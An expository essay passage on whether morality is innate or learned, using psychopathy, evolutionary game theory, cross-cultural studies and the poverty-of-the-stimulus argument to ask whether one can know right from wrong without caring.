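# Innate and learned morality, and what psychopathy shows about knowing right from wrong without caring

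## Two questions about moral learning and the terms they need

Moral psychology studies how people come to tell right from wrong and what makes them act on the difference. Two related disputes in the field are about how much of human moral competence evolution built in and how much each person has to learn, and about whether someone can learn what is right and wrong without being moved by it. The first dispute is old. Prinz, in *Is Morality Innate?*, quotes the philosopher Francis Hutcheson, who wrote in 1725 that the "Author of Nature" had given human beings a moral sense to direct their actions. The standard test case in the second dispute is psychopathy, a pattern of personality traits that includes callousness, lack of remorse, manipulation, impulsiveness and antisocial conduct.

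Suppose four people each find a wallet on a bus, with cash and the owner's address in it. All four grew up among people who hold that you should not keep a found wallet. This is a norm, which is a rule about what people must, may or must not do that others uphold by disapproval or punishment. Ann can report the norm. She can tell you that keeping the wallet is wrong, but if a shop gives her too much change, she has no idea whether the same rule covers it. Ben can apply the norm to new cases. He sees that it covers the extra change and a parcel left at the wrong door, but probably not a coin in the gutter. He still regards it as other people's rule, and applies it as an atheist might work out what a fasting neighbour may eat. Carl endorses the norm as his own standard. He thinks that he too would do wrong to keep the wallet, but he feels no pull to return it. Dora thinks what Carl thinks and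 is moved to return the wallet, even with nobody watching.

Reporting, applying, endorsing and being moved by a norm are four levels of grasping it, and an investigator cannot distinguish them by conduct alone. Dora may keep the money because she is behind with the rent, since being moved means having some motive, and a stronger motive can override it. Ann may hand the wallet in because the driver is looking. Asking whether keeping wallets is wrong does not help either, because all four people give the same answer. Unfamiliar cases distinguish Ann, who can only report the norm, from the others. Separating Ben from Carl, or Carl from Dora, requires evidence of sincerity or motive, which is much harder to get.

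Answering the question of origins does not settle the question of motivation. The linguist Noam Chomsky held that children are born with a universal grammar, yet a speaker can hear that a sentence is malformed without minding. An innate moral grammar might likewise sort acts into permitted and forbidden while leaving its owner as indifferent as Ben. Learned rules can also matter enormously to people. Nobody is born with a rule against working on the Sabbath, but people have given up their jobs rather than break it. Still, if evolution supplied only feelings, and upbringing attached them to rules, then a child with unusually weak feelings might learn every rule and care about none, and psychopathy would be evidence on both questions.

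### How much is built in

"Morality is hardwired" can mean at least three things, which differ greatly in strength. The strongest claim is that evolution supplied moral principles themselves. A child would not have to learn that taking other people's things is wrong, only which things count as other people's. The best-known version of this claim is universal moral grammar, modelled on Chomsky's linguistics. Rex and Abrantes (2016), in *Moral Nativism*, distinguish it from a more modest research programme, which holds that people are predisposed to moralise behaviour with certain contents. On this view, the child learns the rule against taking other people's things from parents and playmates, but picks it up more readily than a rule against, say, whistling. Rex (2016), in a master's thesis, adds a family of models in which evolved features of the mind bias how norms arise and spread from person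 to person. Like the predisposition view, these models concern biases in learning and leave a great deal for each society to fill in.

On the weakest reading, evolution supplied only feelings. Children are born with affection, fear, anger and some discomfort at other people's distress, and everything specifically moral comes from outside. Prinz defends a view close to this one and illustrates it with a flea circus, in which fleas seem to play catch. The trainer coats a tiny ball with a chemical that fleas dislike, and each flea that touches the ball flings it away. The game is a by-product of an aversion that evolved for other reasons. Prinz argues that morality is likewise a by-product of faculties that evolved for other purposes, including a liking for company and alarm at the sound of screaming, which may originally have been only a sign of nearby danger.

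Moral nativism is the view that some specifically moral principles, concepts or learning biases are innate, and not the product of general learning methods such as statistical inference, imitation, instruction and reward, which are not special to morality. The claim that some feelings are innate therefore falls outside moral nativism. Prinz, who rejects nativism, accepts that people may be biologically prone to care about one another. Nativists and their critics disagree about whether anything distinctively moral is innate as well.

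Moral rules could vary between societies even if moral nativism is true. Prinz sorts innate traits by how much the environment can shape them. Some are rigid, like much insect behaviour. Others have a few fixed settings. For example, when the male that leads a group of blue-headed wrasse dies, the largest female turns male. Still others are open-ended, like the song of the starling, which can copy many other birds using mechanisms that evolved for learning songs. An open-ended moral faculty would let children learn almost any norms they encountered. It would still count as innate, provided that general learning could not produce the same result.

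Much also depends on what counts as moral. The lecture notes *Origins of Moral Psychology* quote the psychologist J. K. Hamlin, who defines a moral sense as a tendency to see some acts and individuals as good and deserving of reward and others as bad and deserving of punishment. For Prinz, a moral attitude requires a disposition both to blame others for an act and to feel guilt or shame at doing it oneself. A baby could meet Hamlin's definition but not Prinz's. The two would then disagree about whether the baby has a morality while agreeing on everything it does.

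### What "innate" can mean

The word "innate" has caused confusion for well over a century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009), the biologist Patrick Bateson counted at least six meanings in 1991, and he and the philosopher Matteo Mameli later collected twenty-six candidate definitions and thought eight worth keeping. Three senses matter most in arguments about morality. An innate trait may be one that nobody learns, one that is robust (it develops across a wide range of environments), or one that natural selection favoured.

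These properties don't always go together. Cuts and scratches are unlearned, as the paper *Innateness* points out, but nobody is born with them and selection did not favour them. In an example from the philosopher Stephen Stich, nearly everyone comes to believe that water quenches thirst, so the belief is robust, but people learn it by drinking. In many reptiles, the temperature of the nest determines whether an egg becomes male or female. Selection shaped that system, but the sex of a given animal still depends on the weather.

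Bateson complained that researchers establish one of these properties and then assume another. For instance, they find a trait at birth and infer that upbringing cannot change it. His own work on imprinting, the process by which young birds attach themselves to a parent, showed that a trait can appear very early and still depend closely on particular features of the environment. It is just as easy to make this mistake about norms. A rule found in every society is robust, but the members of each society may have learned it because they all faced the same problem. A bias that selection favoured may produce different norms in different places. In the definition of moral nativism above, "innate" is closest in meaning to "not learned", so evidence about universality or selection bears on it only with a further argument.

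Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a given population that is associated with differences in their genes. It is often mistaken for a measure of innateness. Having one head is about as innate as a human trait can be, but a study can't estimate its heritability because people don't differ in it. Nor can one person's height be divided into a part from genes and a part from food, because both were needed for all of it. A heritability figure for callousness would therefore concern why some people are more callous than others, and would leave open whether moral principles are innate in everyone.

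### Judging, caring and feeling for others

Some norms aren't moral, such as those about which way to face in a lift or how loudly to talk. Psychologists often draw this moral/conventional distinction by asking whether an authority could change the norm. Wearing pyjamas to school is wrong only because of a local rule, which the school could drop, but hitting another child would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it. Ben could draw this distinction perfectly well without caring about either rule. It belongs with the second of the four levels because drawing it takes some understanding of where a norm applies and what it depends on.

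Internalisation is the process by which a norm acquired from others comes to guide a person without supervision and for its own sake. A man who returns wallets when he is alone because he suspects a hidden camera has not internalised the norm, and neither has one who returns them for the reward. A person who has internalised it is in Dora's position. The term applies only to norms acquired from others, so if some moral principles are innate in the strongest sense, they cannot be internalised, although a person might still have to learn to act on them.

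Carl sincerely thinks that keeping the wallet would be wrong but feels nothing that would make him give it back. Philosophers call him an amoralist if he is completely indifferent to all his moral judgments. Motivational internalists hold that a sincere moral judgment necessarily brings some motivation with it, so there could be no amoralist. Externalists hold that the judgment and the motivation are separate, however regularly they occur together. Internalism allows for weakness of will, since the motivation need not be strong enough to make someone act. Internalists usually reply that someone like Carl is really like Ben, and that by "wrong" he means what other people call wrong. Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*, describes talk of that kind as moral discourse "in inverted commas". A definition can easily settle the matter before any evidence is considered. If a moral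 attitude consists in dispositions to guilt and blame, as Prinz proposes, then someone without those dispositions has no moral attitudes, and no experiment could find an amoralist.

Sinnott-Armstrong also describes a legal version of the problem. In many jurisdictions, a defendant is not criminally responsible if a mental disorder left him unable to appreciate that his conduct was wrong. Appreciating in this legal sense requires more than knowing, but statutes and case law don't clearly define what else it requires. It could be endorsement, motivation, or perhaps some feeling for the victim.

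Cognitive empathy is working out what another person feels, and affective empathy is feeling something in response. Someone with only cognitive empathy can tell that the owner of a missing wallet is panicking but isn't upset by it. A con artist needs cognitive empathy to deceive people, but affective empathy would get in the way. Neither kind is the same as a moral judgment, since a person can feel bad for a friend who has cut her finger without thinking that anyone did wrong.

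### Psychopathy and its measurement

The modern idea of psychopathy owes most to the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, who in the 1940s separated it from crime. According to *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021), he characterized the condition by traits such as absence of remorse, shallow emotion and inability to love, behind an outward appearance of normality. In his view, some people with psychopathy would never break the law, and most criminals would not have psychopathy. *Psychopathy is a neglected public health problem* (Chinchilla, Reidy and Kosson, 2026) describes the traits as lying on a continuum, like the features of most mental disorders. Any count of psychopaths, like any count of tall people, therefore depends on the chosen cutoff.

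The usual cutoff for psychopathy comes from the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, or PCL-R, which the psychologist Robert Hare published in 1991. A trained rater interviews the person, reads the case records, and scores 20 items as 0 (absent), 1 (present to some degree) or 2 (definitely present), for a total between 0 and 40. According to the publisher's product page, MHS's *HARE PCL-R*, the interview takes 90 to 120 minutes and the records take another 60. The rater needs the records because lying is one of the traits being scored. Researchers commonly group 18 of the items into four facets, which *Facets of Psychopathy, Intelligence, and Aggressive Antisocial Behaviors in Young Violent Offenders* lists as follows.

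| Facet | Items | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal | superficial charm; grandiose sense of self-worth; pathological lying; manipulation | 8 |
| Affective | lack of remorse or guilt; shallow affect; callousness or lack of empathy; failure to accept responsibility | 8 |
| Lifestyle | need for stimulation; parasitic lifestyle; lack of realistic long-term goals; impulsivity; irresponsibility | 10 |
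| Antisocial | poor behavioural control; early behaviour problems; juvenile delinquency; revoked conditional release; varied criminal record | 10 |
| Outside the facets | promiscuous sexual behaviour; many short marital relationships | 4 |

The conventional North American threshold for psychopathy is a score of 30. *A Latent Profile Analysis of Violent Offenders Based on PCL-R Factor Scores* notes that European samples score lower on average, and many European researchers use 25 instead. In the study of young violent offenders that the list of facets comes from, 15.2% reached 25 but only 4.2% reached 30.

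The affective facet is the most relevant one to the question about motivation, and it contributes at most 8 of the 40 points. Someone who scored zero on it could in principle still reach 32. Such a profile must be very rare, because the facets correlate, but a total above the threshold does not by itself show that a person lacks remorse. There are also further doubts about what the score can prove.

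Studies of the general public mostly rely on self-report scales, on which people rate statements about themselves, because files on people are seldom available outside prisons. The best known are the Levenson Self-Report Psychopathy Scale, Hare's Self-Report Psychopathy Scale and the Psychopathic Personality Inventory. Their thresholds are rather makeshift. Some of the studies that Sanz-García and colleagues reviewed counted a person as psychopathic for scoring 3 or more on at least eight of the sixteen Levenson items that deal with the core personality traits. Others required a standardised score above 70, which is more than two standard deviations above the average of a reference group. If scores follow a bell curve, that rule will pick out about 2% of the reference group, regardless of how psychopathic its members are overall.

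Estimates of prevalence therefore vary. Sanz-García and colleagues pooled 15 studies with 11,497 adults and found a prevalence of 4.5%, but estimates from individual samples ranged from 0 to 21%. The pooled figure was 1.2% in studies that used the PCL-R or one of its versions, and 5.4% in studies that used other instruments. The 1.2% is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0 to 3.7%), but it is the figure to compare with those for prisoners, because nearly all studies of offenders use the same family of instruments. In the North American samples that supplied the PCL-R's norms, 15.7% of male and 10.3% of female prisoners scored 30 or more.

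Clinicians are wary of calling children psychopaths. Researchers who study how psychopathy begins look instead at callous-unemotional traits, which are low guilt, low empathy and shallow feeling in a child or adolescent. These traits correspond roughly to the affective facet of adult psychopathy and do not include a criminal record.

Antisocial personality disorder is a separate diagnosis, although the American psychiatric manual, the DSM-5, describes it as synonymous with psychopathy. Chinchilla and colleagues disagree, because many people who meet the criteria for the disorder are not high in psychopathic traits, and a small minority of people with the traits do not meet the criteria. The disorder is also far more common than psychopathy. *Cultivating conscience* gives rates of 2 to 3% in the general population and, in prison samples, 47% of men and 21% of women. The reason is that its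 criteria are mostly about behaviour. According to Lumen Learning's *Personality Disorders*, a person must be at least 18 and have had conduct problems before the age of 15. They must also show at least three of seven features, such as law-breaking, deceit, recklessness and aggression. Lack of remorse is only one of the seven, so a person can qualify for the diagnosis and still feel guilty.

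## Evolutionary theory and comparisons between societies

Dora loses money by returning the wallet when nobody is watching. Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves than rival genes do, so a gene that made people give up food or money for others ought to disappear. Biologists and anthropologists have proposed several ways such a gene could still spread. According to some proposals, children are born with feelings; according to others, they are born with something close to a rule, or with only a readiness to learn whatever rules their neighbours have.

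### How helping others can pay

In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton showed that a gene can spread by making its owner help relatives, who often carry copies of the same gene. This process is called kin selection. According to Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping when

*rB > C*

where *B* is the benefit to the recipient and *C* is the cost to the helper, both measured in offspring. Relatedness, *r*, is roughly the probability that the recipient shares a given gene with the helper through common descent. Suppose that an act gives the recipient three extra offspring and costs the helper one. Full siblings have a relatedness of 1/2, so helping a sibling is worth 1.5 offspring to the gene, which is more than the cost, and the gene spreads. First cousins have a relatedness of 1/8. Helping a cousin is worth only 0.375, so a gene for doing that dies out. The cousin would have to gain more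 than eight offspring to make the sacrifice pay.

A child born with such tendencies would need no idea of duty. It would only have to grow fond of people who are likely to be its relatives, such as those it grows up with. Kin selection therefore predicts innate feelings towards only a small circle of people, rather than an innate idea of duty. Bees, as Prinz points out, die defending their colonies, but they are not thought to have a moral sense.

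In 1971, the biologist Robert Trivers argued that unrelated people can gain from helping each other if they are likely to meet again. In a single encounter, a person gains more by cheating, whatever the other person does. When two people meet repeatedly, the result can change. If the helper still loses 1 (*C*) and the other person gains 3 (*B*), two people who always help each gain 2 per meeting. A person who always cheats someone playing "tit for tat" (help first, then do whatever the other did last time) gains 3 once and nothing afterwards. Returning favours therefore beats cheating when *wB > C*, where *w* is the probability of another meeting. In this example, *w* must be above 1/3. This is Hamilton's rule with *w* in place of relatedness.

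Reciprocity of this kind could have produced gratitude, guilt and anger at cheats. These feelings already have some content, since they respond to whether people return favours, but some theorists think that natural selection produced more than these feelings. The psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argued in 1992 that people have a specialised ability to detect cheats. They used logic puzzles in which people choose whom to check. Most people do badly at testing a claim such as "If a woman eats salad, then she drinks diet soda", because they forget to check the women who are not drinking diet soda. They do well at finding children who have broken the rule "If you watch TV, your room has to be clean".

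Prinz objects that people have to check whether a generalisation is true in the first puzzle, but find out who has broken a rule in the second. People also do well with rules that are merely prudent, such as unloading any guns kept in the house. The experiments therefore fit a general ability to reason about rules at least as well as an ability that evolved for catching cheats. Prinz is also sympathetic to an argument that genes could not have made people generous to non-relatives, because stingy people would have exploited generous ones until the genes for generosity died out. This is a good argument against unconditional generosity, but it is weaker against tit for tat, in which people stop helping those who cheat.

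Tit for tat describes two people who can't change partners. Baumard, André and Sperber (2013), in *A Mutualistic Approach to Morality*, start from the fact that people often can. Suppose two hunters catch ten kilos of meat together, and each could easily find an equally good partner. A hunter who offers his partner only three kilos will soon lose him, while one who offers seven keeps less than he could get elsewhere. Competition for partners pushes the split towards five kilos each, or towards a larger share for whoever contributes more.

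Baumard and his co-authors conclude that partner choice gave people an innate sense of fairness, which is much closer to a principle than fondness for one's brother. They also argue that the motive is probably genuine. Because people gossip and nobody can be sure of being unobserved, someone who only pretends to be fair constantly risks exposure. Really being fair may be the safer way to keep a good reputation. Partner choice comes closest of all these accounts to explaining why Dora returns a stranger's wallet when she is alone.

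The psychologist Michael Tomasello puts more weight on people's need for one another. In *Two Key Steps in the Evolution of Human Cooperation* (2012), he and his colleagues propose that early humans came to depend on foraging together. A hunter who cannot bring down an antelope alone is worse off when his partner goes hungry, so feeding the partner can benefit him even if the partner is unrelated and never returns the favour. If the hunter gives up 1 unit of benefit and the partner gains 3, the hunter comes out ahead when more than a third of the partner's gain returns to him through later hunts. This interdependence would have favoured concern for one's partners. Later, they suggest, as groups grew and competed, people came to identify with the whole group and its way of doing things. The theory predicts both an innate concern for partners and a readiness to adopt local norms.

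Genes and culture may also have shaped each other. In *Culture–Gene Coevolution, Norm-Psychology and the Emergence of Human Prosociality*, Chudek and Henrich (2011) start with ancestors who already learned a great deal by copying. Copying produced local customs, and groups came to punish or shun people who ignored them. Children who were slow to notice the customs grew up to have fewer allies and mates, so selection favored genes that made children look out for norms and want to follow them. Groups of such children could then sustain more norms, including arbitrary ones, which put slow learners at a greater disadvantage.

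In *A Framework for the Psychology of Norms*, Sripada and Stich (2006) describe the kind of mind that could result. One mechanism picks up norms from other people's behaviour and stores them. Another makes people want to comply with the stored norms and punish those who don't. Neither mechanism determines the content of the norms, so the theory predicts only a readiness to learn them, like the starling's readiness to learn songs. This division is relevant to psychopathy because, if only the second mechanism failed, a person could report and apply every norm in the society but feel no motivation to follow any of them.

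A mind of this kind would not obviously make moral nativism true. People would learn the rule against theft through the same mechanism as the rule about which way to face in a lift. A learning bias for norms in general is more specialised than imitation or statistical inference, but it may not be specifically moral.

### Adaptation or by-product

The philosopher Richard Joyce argues in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006) that natural selection favoured moral judgment itself. People often know that cooperating will benefit them in the long run but yield to temptation anyway. According to Joyce, the belief that an act is forbidden stops people from rationalizing it. A man is less likely to talk himself into stealing while the owner is asleep if he thinks theft is wrong than if he thinks it merely unwise. Ancestors who made such judgments would have cooperated more reliably and benefited as a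 result.

Prinz's rival view is that the emotions evolved for other purposes and societies turned them into morality. Parents everywhere find that penalising a child's behaviour can change it, and the child comes to associate bad feelings with the act. Prinz argues that even the incest taboo depends on society. Inbreeding harms offspring, so selection probably gave people an aversion to sex with close relatives. But rotten food also disgusts people, and they don't condemn someone who enjoys it. To turn avoidance into a taboo, a society has to punish offenders and teach them shame. Prinz cites a survey by Thornhill (1991) in which only 44% of cultures had a taboo on incest within the immediate family.

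Other sceptics concede more to evolution. Machery and Mallon (2010), in *Evolution of Morality*, accept that a capacity for learning and enforcing norms may well have evolved, but they find no good evidence that selection produced a distinctively moral kind of norm. Machery later argued that the distinction between moral and other norms is a historical invention of particular societies. Kim Sterelny, in *Moral Nativism: A Sceptical Response* (2010), agrees that thinking in terms of norms is probably an adaptation, but argues that it develops reliably because adults organise the environment in which children learn. If he is right, moral thinking could be an adaptation and still be learned.

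Both sides can accept all the reasoning about kin, favours and partners. Even if hunters who shared equally left more descendants, that would not show why they shared. Selection acts on what hunters do, and a hunter might share equally because he thinks it his duty, because he likes his partner, because he is afraid of losing him, or because his mother slapped him whenever he grabbed. The usefulness of moral thinking today does not show that people evolved to think morally either, since reading is extremely useful and writing is too recent for people to have evolved to read. To choose between Joyce and Prinz, one needs to know whether children form moral concepts before, or without, the kind of training Prinz describes, and whether general learning could produce those concepts.

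### What sixty societies approve of

If evolution supplied moral content, that content should appear in nearly every society. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) describes one test of this. Its theory, morality-as-cooperation, holds that morality is a collection of biological and cultural solutions to recurrent problems of cooperation. The researchers used game theory to derive seven kinds of cooperative behaviour that they predicted people in every society would consider good: helping kin, helping one's group, reciprocating (which includes revenge), being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting property.

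Curry and colleagues tested the prediction on 60 societies from the Human Relations Area Files, a large archive of ethnographies. Earlier researchers had selected these societies to represent the world's regions, requiring at least 1,200 pages of reliable material on each and an ethnographer who had stayed for more than a year. Curry and colleagues extracted 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms, and coders judged whether each one presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. In 961 of the 962 resulting observations, the behaviour was considered morally good. The exception was among the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft as a display of dominance, although in seven other paragraphs they approved of respect for property.

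This is good evidence that societies rarely condemn these behaviours, but weaker evidence that all societies moralise all seven. The average society had evidence for only 4.4 of them, and dividing disputed resources appeared in just nine of the 60. Curry and colleagues attribute some of the gaps to thin records, since they found more of the seven values in societies whose records had more paragraphs. The coding was also generous, with a bare mention of "property rights" counted as approval, and two of the three coders helped write the study.

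In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) extended the survey to 256 societies by using a computer to count words in 9,653 paragraphs. They compiled a list of words for each of the seven values, such as "clan" for family and "give-and-take" for reciprocity. To check the method, they compared its results with the earlier hand-coding of the original 60 societies. The figures below are the percentages of societies in which each method found each value.

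| Value | Original 60, by hand | Original 60, by word count | Other 196, by word count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 78 | 88 | 78 |
| Group | 73 | 95 | 88 |
| Reciprocity | 72 | 88 | 69 |
| Bravery (heroism) | 53 | 92 | 78 |
| Respect (deference) | 58 | 92 | 81 |
| Fairness | 15 | 58 | 43 |
| Property | 90 | 85 | 76 |

The two methods agreed poorly. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored between 0.08 and 0.25, depending on the value. The program flagged 579 paragraphs as expressing family values, but human coders had found those values in only 110 of them. Alfano and colleagues argue that the program probably overestimates by about the same amount everywhere, so that the 196 new societies resemble the original 60. They may, but the program found fairness in 58% of societies while human readers found it in 15%, so its results add little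 to the hand-coded ones. Counting the word "clan" also can't show that anyone approves of helping the clan.

The spot checks in the same study are more informative. Alfano and colleagues quote an ethnographer who found that the !Kung San of southern Africa do not value fighting and have no ideal of brave, aggressive masculinity. Another reported that Pashtun families encourage their children to steal from other houses. Alfano and colleagues treat most such cases as conflicts between cooperative values, such as courage outweighing respect for property. That may be true of daring theft, but this kind of explanation makes the theory hard to refute, because a defender can nearly always find another kind of cooperation that an apparent exception serves.

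The psychologist Paul Bloom, commenting on Curry and colleagues, says that their theory makes no specific claims about what is innate and what is learned. He also asks why people see cooperation as a duty when they could simply like it, as they like ice cream. He adds that people moralise many things that have little to do with cooperation, including sex and the treatment of corpses. Curry and colleagues reply that sexual morality may yet prove to be about cooperation, and suggest that rules about corpses protect others from infection. They acknowledge that their theory predicts that morality rests on several innate adaptations only if they also assume that some innate machinery underlies it. Their survey does not test that assumption.

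### Why universality does not prove innateness

Nobody is born knowing how to make fire, weapons or clothing, yet nearly every society has them, because people everywhere face cold and hunger. Prinz applies the same reasoning to morals. A society whose members could hit one another at will would not last long, and people seldom benefit from punching their neighbours, so rules against violence would appear even if every child had to learn them. According to Prinz, anyone who argues that a moral rule is innate because it is universal must show that the rule is universal, that it cannot be explained in this way, and that the innate mechanisms behind it are specific to morality.

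Prinz doubts that the rule against harm meets even the first requirement. Among the Ilongot of the Philippines, a boy did not count as a man until he had taken the head of an innocent person from another village. Societies permit harm in war, punishment, initiation and sport, and they disagree about who may suffer it. The nativist can reply that there is a universal rule against harm with local exceptions. Prinz answers that if anything can be an exception, the rule amounts to avoiding harm except when harm is all right. This answer seems too hasty, because societies typically demand a reason for killing someone but not for leaving him alone. That asymmetry is a real regularity, though it doesn't show that anything is innate.

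Differences between societies also bear on which parts of morality evolution could have fixed. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-Scale Societies Exhibit Fundamental Variation in the Role of Intentions in Moral Judgment*, asked people in ten societies to judge wrongdoers who had acted deliberately, by accident or with some excuse. Eight of the societies were traditional and small-scale, including hunter-gatherers and herders, and two were Western. People in all ten gave intentions and excuses some weight, but how much varied greatly between societies and between kinds of offence. If there is an innate principle that accidents excuse, local norms must be able to strengthen or weaken it considerably.

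Sharing also varies between societies. Prinz describes a study by Henrich and colleagues (2004) of the ultimatum game in fifteen small-scale societies. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Western players typically offer about 45%. The Machiguenga of Peru offered 26% on average, and their most common offer was 15%. Prinz attributes the difference to how people make a living. The Machiguenga farm small family plots and seldom rely on anyone outside the family, while societies that trade heavily or hunt very large game make more equal offers. Even the Machiguenga offered far more than 1%, so the results are compatible with a weak innate tendency to share that each society adjusts.

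Part of what develops may be the capacity to respond to norms. House, Kanngiesser and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Norm Psychology Leads to Societal Diversity in Prosocial Behaviour and Development*, studied sharing in eight societies. Adults' sharing depended on what others in their society considered right. The researchers also gave children new information about which choice was right, and the children's responsiveness to it developed similarly in all eight societies. Over the same years, in middle childhood, children in different societies began to differ in how much they shared.

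This is roughly what Chudek and Henrich's theory predicts, because children in different places developed a similar readiness to learn norms and used it to learn different ones. It counts against the idea that evolution fixed how much people should share. It does not rule out general learning, since children everywhere also learn to take adults' word about food, animals and the names of things. Someone who denies moral nativism could say the children were applying the same trust to statements about what is right.

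### Psychopathy as an evolved strategy

Someone who ignores norms can do very well in a society of people who follow them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, standard evolutionary game theory predicts stable mixtures of cooperators and cheats. Linda Mealey proposed in *The Sociobiology of Sociopathy* (1995) that psychopathy is the human version of such a cheating strategy, and that selection maintains it in a small, fixed percentage of people.

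The hawk-dove game shows how selection could hold a minority at a fixed size. Two animals compete for a prize worth 1. Hawks fight for it, and doves give way. When two hawks meet, one wins the prize and the other suffers an injury that costs 50, so each gets an average of (1 − 50)/2, or −24.5. A hawk that meets a dove takes the whole prize. Two doves get half each on average, and a dove that meets a hawk gets nothing. If a fraction *p* of the population are hawks, the average payoffs are:

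hawk: −24.5*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 − 25.5*p*

dove: 0.5(1 − *p*) = 0.5 − 0.5*p*

The two are equal when *p* = 1/50, or 2%, which is the prize divided by the cost of injury.

| Share of hawks | Average payoff to a hawk | Average payoff to a dove |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.745 | 0.495 |
| 2% | 0.490 | 0.490 |
| 4% | −0.020 | 0.480 |

When hawks are rare, they mostly meet doves, outdo them, and increase. When hawks are more common, they injure one another too often and decline. Biologists call this negative frequency-dependent selection. The 2% figure comes from setting the penalty for injury at 50, and a penalty of 10 would have given 10% hawks, so the figure's closeness to estimates of how common psychopathy is proves nothing. The same equilibrium also arises if every animal fights on 2% of occasions, so the model does not by itself predict a distinct type of individual. Psychopathy doesn't look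 much like a distinct type either, since psychopathic traits come in degrees.

Mealey's proposal would nevertheless explain how someone can know right from wrong without caring. People who live by exploiting trust need to know exactly what others expect of them. Selection would favour people who, like Ben, can apply norms to new cases, and would remove only the motivation to obey them. If psychopathy is instead a disorder, there is no particular reason why it should leave moral knowledge intact.

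*Is Psychopathy a Mental Disorder or an Adaptation?* (Pullman, Refaie and colleagues, 2021) summarises Mealey's distinction between primary psychopathy, a strategy that some people inherit, and secondary psychopathy, a strategy that people adopt when their circumstances make it advantageous. Pullman and colleagues find little evidence for the secondary type. A harsh family environment generally predicts seriously antisocial behaviour in young people, but not in those with high callous-unemotional traits, who are more prone to it whatever their family is like.

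Mealey's theory drew criticism from the start. Crusio (1995), in *The sociopathy of sociobiology*, called the evolutionary reasoning logically flawed and the genetic evidence overinterpreted. In *The sociobiology of sociopathy: An alternative hypothesis* (2004), he argued that at least one other hypothesis explains the data equally well. Blair and Morton (1995), in *Putting cognition into sociopathy*, objected that Mealey moved from evolution to behaviour without describing the mental processes that connect them, and that she wrongly assumed children learn morality through punishment. A later review, *Is it good to be bad*, proposes that whether psychopathic traits lead a person to have more descendants depends on environment, upbringing and culture, in which case there may be no single answer to whether the traits are adaptive.

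Testing the theory requires a way to distinguish an adaptation from a disorder. Researchers on both sides often define a disorder as a harmful dysfunction, meaning that a mechanism fails to do what it evolved to do and people regard the results as bad. Psychopathy is plainly harmful, so the dispute is about whether it is a dysfunction. Krupp, Sewall and colleagues (2013), in *Psychopathy, adaptation, and disorder*, defend their earlier finding that offenders with more psychopathic traits were less violent towards genetic relatives. They interpret this as a sign of nepotism, which Hamilton's rule predicts for a working strategy and which a general breakdown would not obviously produce. Their critics dispute this interpretation.

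Pullman and colleagues also cite studies in which people with higher psychopathy scores had more children. This helps Mealey less than it seems to, because hawks do no better than doves at the equilibrium in the hawk-dove game. If psychopathic people do leave more descendants today, either the traits should be spreading or present conditions differ from those in which the balance arose.

Pullman and colleagues used handedness to test whether psychopathy results from disturbed early brain development. Left-handed and mixed-handed people are somewhat more common among those who had such disturbances, for instance from complications at birth. If psychopathy had the same origin, fewer psychopathic people should be right-handed. The researchers combined 16 comparisons involving 1,818 participants and measured differences in standard deviations (*d*). A positive *d* meant that the more psychopathic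 group contained more people who were not right-handed. For schizophrenia, an earlier meta-analysis had found a *d* of 0.24.

| Comparison | Participants | *d* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High and low scorers in the community | 757 | 0.14 | −0.04 to 0.32 |
| Psychopathic and other offenders | 966 | 0.09 | −0.05 to 0.23 |
| Psychopathic and other psychiatric patients | 95 | −0.10 | −0.80 to 0.61 |

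None of the differences was statistically significant. One large study dominated the community comparison, and when Pullman and colleagues reduced its weight, the estimate fell to 0.01, with an interval from −0.24 to 0.26. They conclude that the results fail to support the disorder model and partly support the adaptive one. But the community intervals still include an effect as large as the one for schizophrenia, and 95 patients are far too few for a firm conclusion. The result for offenders fits the prediction they had derived from the disorder model. They had reasoned that many ordinary prisoners have had disturbed development, so psychopathic prisoners should be right-handed more often than other prisoners if psychopathy is an adaptation, and equally often if it is a disorder.

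Offenders who scored high on the interpersonal and affective traits showed a hint of the adaptive pattern. They were right-handed more often than low scorers (*d* = −0.27), but this figure comes from three samples after the removal of an outlier, and its confidence interval just reaches zero. Those who scored high on the behavioural traits tended to be right-handed less often. If both tendencies are real, callousness and impulsive law-breaking may have different origins, and a total psychopathy score would hide the difference. Handedness would also be ordinary if callousness were the far end of normal variation in temperament. In that case, selection need not have favoured callousness.

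## Whether children could learn moral rules from the evidence they get

The dispute between Joyce and Prinz depends partly on how much children could learn by general methods. If children know more about right and wrong than they could have learned that way from what they see and hear, they must have had innate help. This is the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. Chomsky made it famous as a case for innate grammar, and moral nativists have adapted it.

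### The argument for language

The lecture notes *Origins of Moral Psychology* set the argument out in six steps, roughly as follows.

1. Children acquire some piece of knowledge, *X*.
2. To acquire *X* from data alone, a child would need evidence of a particular kind.
3. Children don't get that evidence.
4. So they don't acquire *X* from data alone.
5. Children acquire everything either from data alone or with innate help.
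6. So they acquire *X* with innate help.

Steps 2 and 3 are the hard ones to establish. Margolis and Laurence argue in *In Defense of Nativism* that the nativist has to show that general learning could not have produced children's knowledge from the evidence they get. Showing that the knowledge goes beyond the evidence is not enough, because all generalisation does that. For example, someone who has eaten a few curries can recognise a new one, but this doesn't show that they have an innate faculty for recognising curry.

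They give the example of English-speaking children who go through a stage of asking questions such as "What do you think what Cookie Monster eats?" Adults never put in the second "what", so the children aren't copying them. The children repeat single words like "who" and "what" in one particular position, but they don't repeat phrases like "which Smurf". German, which these children have never heard, allows an extra question word under a similar restriction. It is hard to see how the children could have learned this pattern from the statistics of English.

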